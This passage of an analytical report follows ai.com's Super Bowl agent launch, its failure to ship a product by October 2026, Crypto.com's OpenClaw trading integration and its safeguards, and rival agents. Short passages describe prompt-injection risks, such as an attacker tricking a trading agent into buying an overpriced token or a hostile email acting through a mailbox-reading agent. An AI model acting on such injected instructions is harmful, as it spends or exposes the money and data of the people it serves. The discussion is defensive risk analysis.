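| The campaign and one year's cost of the domain | $22 million | $73 |
| The campaign and the full price of the domain | $85 million | $283 |

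The third row includes $7 million for the domain, which is a 10 percent annual return on its price. This is fairer than the last row because the company keeps the domain.

The people who signed up had only reserved a name. Fifty dollars each would be a reasonable price if they were paying customers. If one in 20 eventually subscribes and each subscriber yields $10 a month after costs, the campaign will have bought 15,000 subscribers at $1,000 each and will take more than eight years to earn the money back. Ai.com would need 125,000 subscribers, or about 42 percent of those who signed up, to recover it within one year. This calculation leaves out people who remember the commercial and join later, who could matter a lot for a company that was almost unknown a week earlier.

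### Reactions to the night

Most of the immediate press reaction was unfavourable. Tech Brew named the commercial "worst in show" and suggested that the site crashed because so many people were confused about what ai.com was. Gazetteer SF called it "extremely vague".

Some of this was general weariness with AI advertising. Nearly a quarter of the Super Bowl's commercials were about AI, according to Tech Brew, and a Harris poll before the game found that consumers were mostly negative about seeing more of them. Marszalek's involvement also invited comparison with 2022, when cryptocurrency companies spent $54 million on Super Bowl advertising shortly before their market collapsed.

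Marszalek said he was "happy with the outcome", and the commercial worked as advertising. It was made in two weeks without a celebrity, and it led more people to look up its brand than commercials from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did. EDO credits ai.com with 43 percent of the engagement that AI services got from the game, compared with 26 percent for Claude. The outage may have added to the publicity, since much of the next day's coverage was about the crash.

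The advertisement failed as a product launch, and the outage was only a small part of the reason. Even if the site had worked perfectly, every visitor would have left without an agent. Claude had a lower EDO score, but viewers could download it and start using it that night. *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026), a post from the app-data company Appfigures, estimates that Claude's downloads rose from an average of 62,000 a day to 225,000. Part of that rise came before the game, when Anthropic was already promoting its commercials online.

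The Google button put people off for reasons unrelated to its capacity. One of TBPN's hosts told Marszalek about stopping at the login page, where the choice was between a personal Gmail account that held the host's whole life and a work account with its own privacy rules. The host wanted to try ai.com without connecting either. Marszalek replied that it was hard to get a feel for what the agent could do without connecting an email account.

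## From the launch to December 2026

On 15 February 2026, a week after the commercial, visitors to ai.com could still only reserve a handle. Willison gave this as his evidence when he wrote that the product looked like "vaporware". His judgment has held up well, since ai.com had still not opened its agent to the public in mid-October, eight months later. The evidence he gave was weak for so strong a claim, because many real products arrive a week late and Marszalek had said that his company had been building an agent since mid-2025. However, Marszalek had also promised an agent within 60 seconds, on a date he chose himself.

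### Steinberger goes to OpenAI

On the same day, Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, announced that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and that OpenAI would keep supporting it (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote in his own post that he had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking to the major AI labs. He said he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but he had already spent 13 years building a company and did not want to do it again.

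ai.com lost no rights to the software, because OpenClaw's licence lets anyone use it. But OpenAI now employed the person who knew the code best, and Steinberger's next goal was very close to Marszalek's. He wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use". He thought this would take "a much broader change", more thought about safety, and access to the newest models and research. Marszalek had said a week earlier that ai.com had already made OpenClaw both secure and easy to use. Steinberger had some reason to stress the remaining work, since it helped explain why he was joining a large laboratory. Even so, his estimate is more believable than Marszalek's, given how little time ai.com had spent on OpenClaw.

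By the summer the foundation was a registered American non-profit with full-time staff, according to a post by OpenClaw. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions and also leads a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs. OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors, so the project is formally independent but depends on OpenAI for some of its money and for its lead developer.

Other large companies were building on the same free code. In March, Nvidia released an early preview of NemoClaw, which adds security controls to OpenClaw. Microsoft later announced Scout, an always-on agent for businesses that also uses OpenClaw. The foundation says 4.5 million new "claws" appear every week. That figure probably counts downloads, many of them automatic, because it is far higher than the half a million systems estimated on OpenClaw's own homepage.

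### Crypto.com's trading agent

Marszalek's other company, Crypto.com, released a working connection to OpenClaw in early March. Its announcement, *OpenClaw API Integration Is Live in the Crypto.com App*, is undated, but the rival exchange MEXC (2026) published a report with the same title on 3 March.

Crypto.com customers must supply their own agent, a working copy of OpenClaw on a home computer or a rented server. A feature called Agent Key connects it to their Crypto.com account. According to Killian's *How to set up OpenClaw on Crypto.com*, the customer creates a key in the Crypto.com app, which consists of two long codes, and pastes both into OpenClaw's settings. The customer also chooses when the key expires (30 days in Killian's example) and whether the agent may trade, see balances or receive market data.

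If the customer then texts "buy $500 of bitcoin" on WhatsApp, OpenClaw turns the message into an order and sends it to Crypto.com with the key. Crypto.com fills the order immediately at the best available price. According to Crypto.com's help page *OpenClaw Trading Overview*, the agent can place only these "market orders" and can trade only cryptocurrency. So it cannot leave an order with Crypto.com to sell if bitcoin falls below a certain price. An agent could imitate such an order by checking the price on a timer, but that works only while the computer is on and the model reads the price correctly. Customers in Canada and South Korea cannot use the feature.

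The main safeguard is a weekly budget of between $1,000 and $20,000, which the customer sets in the app. According to *Weekly Trading Budget*, the budget counts purchases and sales together over a rolling seven days. If a customer with a $10,000 budget has the agent buy $6,000 of ether on Monday, only $4,000 is left for the rest of the week. If the price starts to fall on Wednesday, the agent can sell only $4,000 of the ether, and the customer would have to raise the budget or sell the rest by hand.

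The weekly budget limits how much the agent trades, which is only loosely related to how much it can lose. Buying and selling bitcoin all week would cost little more than fees and small price differences. But if an attacker tricked the agent into buying an obscure token at an inflated price, the customer could lose most of the week's budget in one order.

The agent cannot withdraw or transfer money, so a thief who steals the key cannot simply empty the account. But Crypto.com warns that the thief can still trade. With a $20,000 budget and a 30-day key, a thief who goes unnoticed could make $100,000 of trades, because the budget can refill on days 7, 14, 21 and 28.

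Crypto.com's documents are inconsistent about whether the customer has to approve each trade. According to the small print of the announcement, a trade happens only after "explicit confirmation", but Killian describes confirmation as an option that some set-ups support. The customer confirms by chat, through OpenClaw. If someone with a stolen key can trade up to the limit, Crypto.com's servers presumably don't check for confirmation, so this safeguard depends on OpenClaw working properly. The "stop all trading" command may depend on it too. The budget and the ban on withdrawals are probably more reliable because they belong to the key itself, and deleting the key in the app is probably the safest way to stop a malfunctioning agent.

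Crypto.com Exchange, the company's separate trading platform, has its own connection. *Crypto.com Exchange AI Agent Skill Now Available* describes a skill with which OpenClaw, Claude and other agents can place, manage and cancel orders there. The set-up guide, *Connect Crypto.com Exchange to OpenClaw AI Agents*, mentions no weekly budget but recommends a separate sub-account, which limits the agent to the money the customer puts in it. It also tells customers to restrict the key to the internet address of the computer that runs OpenClaw, so that a stolen key would not work from anywhere else. Crypto.com disclaims liability for losses in both versions.

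None of these documents mentions ai.com, even where it would be an obvious recommendation. Killian tells customers that their agent can be "local or hosted" but does not suggest a host. Crypto.com's *Support* page refers anyone who has trouble installing or running OpenClaw to the software's own documentation and community. Three weeks before the feature came out, Marszalek had advertised a version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skills. The simplest explanation is that ai.com had no agent to offer, though Crypto.com, which has financial regulators to satisfy, may instead have wanted to keep its distance from a new company.

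### The job cuts

On 19 March Crypto.com announced it was cutting about 12 percent of its workforce. The Straits Times put the number at roughly 180 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto.com Cuts 12% of Staff and Pins Job Losses on AI Push* (2026). The company said it needed fewer staff because it was using AI throughout the business. Marszalek wrote on X that companies that do not make this change immediately "will fail".

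AI may be only part of the reason for the job cuts. Crypto.com had already cut its staff twice since 2022, according to Stocktwits' *After Jack Dorsey's Block, Crypto.com Cuts Jobs In AI Push* (2026). The company cut about 5 percent in the first round, which it blamed on the economy, and 20 percent in the second, after its rival FTX collapsed. *Crypto.com Cuts 12% of Workforce* (Shein, 2026) points out that other cryptocurrency companies were also cutting costs in March 2026. Crypto.com's chief executive also had a commercial reason to attribute the cuts to AI, because he was trying to sell AI agents.

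The reported figures imply that Crypto.com had about 1,500 employees before the cut, half as many as in 2021. Nothing in the coverage connects the cuts with ai.com or suggests that any of the staff moved there.

### ai.com in the summer and autumn

ai.com published very little about its progress. On 7 August its news page still carried a single item, *ai.com Launches Autonomous AI Agents to Accelerate the Arrival of AGI*, the launch announcement from February.

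On 30 September the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph reported that users still saw a message telling them they were in a queue. A spokesperson for ai.com said that the company was still building in "stealth mode", a term new companies use for a period when they hide their plans from competitors. Although the term fits the company's later silence, it is an odd description of a company that had introduced itself to a television audience of 125 million.

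A copy of the homepage from 14 October shows the same situation. The page is titled *AI Agents That Can Do Anything You Can*, and its description for search engines is in the present tense. It states that ai.com "lets you create an agent with its own computer", which can use any application. Someone who arrived from a search engine would have had good reason to expect a product, but the page itself had the "beta" label, a "start" button and an invitation to claim a username.

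That is the latest date for which ai.com's status is confirmed. There seem to be no reports of a release between then and 5 December, and the press would almost certainly have covered one, given how much it wrote about the domain and the commercial. So ai.com had probably not released its agent 300 days after the Super Bowl, though it may have let in a few testers without announcing it.

### What other companies released

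ai.com's October 2026 description is very close to what OpenAI had offered 15 months earlier. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, July 2025) describes an agent that completes tasks "using its own computer". One suggested request was to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients.

By 26 February, 18 days after the Super Bowl commercial, the search company Perplexity was also promoting Perplexity Computer, which runs on Perplexity's servers. According to Goldman (2026), its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that "even your mom" could give it tasks by text, whereas OpenClaw had taken Perplexity's own engineers a long time to set up. Ai.com had used almost exactly the same sales pitch.

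In March Anthropic gave Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, direct control of the user's Mac, letting it click, scroll and operate applications. By default, Cowork asks before editing files and works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits the damage from mistakes. *Beyond OpenClaw*, an article in the newsletter AI to ROI, reports that users found Cowork much easier to set up than OpenClaw, but that it had corrupted files in testing and was still unpredictable on sensitive tasks.

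In April, OpenAI added agents that a whole team can share (OpenAI, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). Its larger release for individuals was ChatGPT Work on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it breaks a large project into steps and can work on it for hours, using the customer's files and connected apps. Customers can follow its progress and approve important actions, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). ChatGPT Work can also run tasks on a schedule or watch for changes, which was one of OpenClaw's main attractions in February.

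In August xAI released Grok Bot, whose agents each have their own cloud computer and log into the customer's apps, according to Enterprise DNA's *AI Pulse · Frontier Labs Watch*. In late September the brokerage Robinhood released trading agents. Trading was the first example ai.com had given of what its own agents would "soon" do.

Meta and OpenAI released always-on personal agents within about a week of each other, with Meta's Muse first and OpenAI's "dots" following on 29 September. Dots run on the GPT-6 Astra model, connect to more than 4,000 apps and accept messages through ChatGPT, Slack and Teams, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their uses. Customers can control what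 dots do and which actions need approval, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches Dots, Always-on AI Agents* (2026).

| Agent | Released in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Computer | February | Subscribers at $200 a month |
| Claude Cowork, with control of a Mac | March | Claude subscribers (plans start at $20 a month), as a research preview |
| ChatGPT Work | July | Everyone in the desktop app; Plus and higher plans on the web and phones |
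| Grok Bot | August | Subscribers to three premium plans, as a beta |
| Dots | September | Pro and Business Premium subscribers in certain markets |
| ai.com | Announced for 8 February | No public access by 14 October |

The entry for ChatGPT Work combines OpenAI's release notes with PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*, which reports that it was available in the desktop app on every plan. Dots cost more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) refer to plans called "Pro 100" and "Pro 500", presumably named for their monthly prices in dollars, so a customer would probably pay at least $100 a month. The cheaper products all have usage limits, so the prices are not directly comparable.

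### What the address is worth now

Marszalek justified buying ai.com by arguing that a memorable name would stand out once many companies offered much the same product. Many now do, but his argument assumed that ai.com would offer that product too.

The new agents also make a web address less important, because people reach them through software they already use and don't have to remember or type an address. A ChatGPT customer can try Work in the same app they already use for ChatGPT, and the owner of a dot can message it in Slack.

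Muse is the clearest example of how an existing audience can help a new product. It "exploded in popularity" within a week of Meta's conference, according to *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026). Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, wrote that Meta could bring a capable personal agent to billions of users, International Business Times reported. One week is too short to show that people will keep using Muse, and Anmuth was writing for investors. Still, ai.com had needed a Super Bowl commercial to get 300,000 sign-ups, while Meta could show Muse to far more people at little extra cost.

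Customers who choose a rival now may also be hard to win back. After a few months, an agent has access to its owner's accounts and notes about their habits. Switching to ai.com would mean reconnecting every account and waiting for a new agent to learn the same things. A good name can persuade people to look at a product, but most would want a better reason to switch.

At the 10 percent return assumed earlier for the domain, the 300-day delay in releasing a product cost about $5.8 million. Losing the people who signed up could easily cost more. If the campaign cost $50 per sign-up and half of those 300,000 people no longer care, ai.com has lost $7.5 million worth of advertising.

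None of this necessarily lowers the resale price of ai.com. The address is unique, and the companies that now sell agents have customers to send there. OpenAI, for example, already had a famous product when it bought chat.com. ai.com might also succeed late, since Crypto.com's surge in trading came six years after it bought its name. But the address is probably much less useful to a newcomer trying to win customers than it was in February, when OpenClaw had fewer easy alternatives.

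### The case for waiting

There is a good argument for keeping an agent like this from the public until it is safe. An agent that reads email is still vulnerable to prompt injection, and customers bear most of the resulting losses under ai.com's contract. If the product had worked on Super Bowl night, a company with no record in AI security could have gained access to hundreds of thousands of mailboxes in two days, using software it had adapted in a few weeks.

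AI to ROI makes a similar argument about workplace agents: "Governance must precede deployment, not follow it." It suggests letting an agent draft anything but requiring a person's approval before any irreversible action. The argument is at least as strong for consumers, who have no security department to set rules or notice problems.

Some rival products also support the case for caution. One is Cowork, which corrupted files, and another is Agent OS, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched in August. Agent OS lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on customers' accounts without built-in loss limits, according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026). Crypto.com's weekly budget is a more careful design, because Binance's customers have to limit the risk themselves through sub-accounts.

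It is less clear that ai.com was waiting for this reason. "Stealth mode" is not a safety explanation, and the company does not appear to have published any tests or audits that would support one. OpenAI was more open in the same week. On 28 September, the day before it launched dots, it disclosed that it was holding back a new model because its own researchers had raised security concerns, as Huamani reports.

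Companies can also release an agent in stages. Anthropic labelled Cowork a research preview, and OpenAI gave dots to a limited group of subscribers first. ai.com could have given the first thousand people in its queue an agent that reads their calendar and drafts messages but cannot send them or open web pages. It would be much less useful than the one ai.com announced. But a hostile email could do little harm through it, and the company would learn how people use the agent before giving it more access.

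The safety argument also doesn't justify the commercial, because Marszalek knew how unfinished the product was and could have used the slot to advertise Crypto.com.
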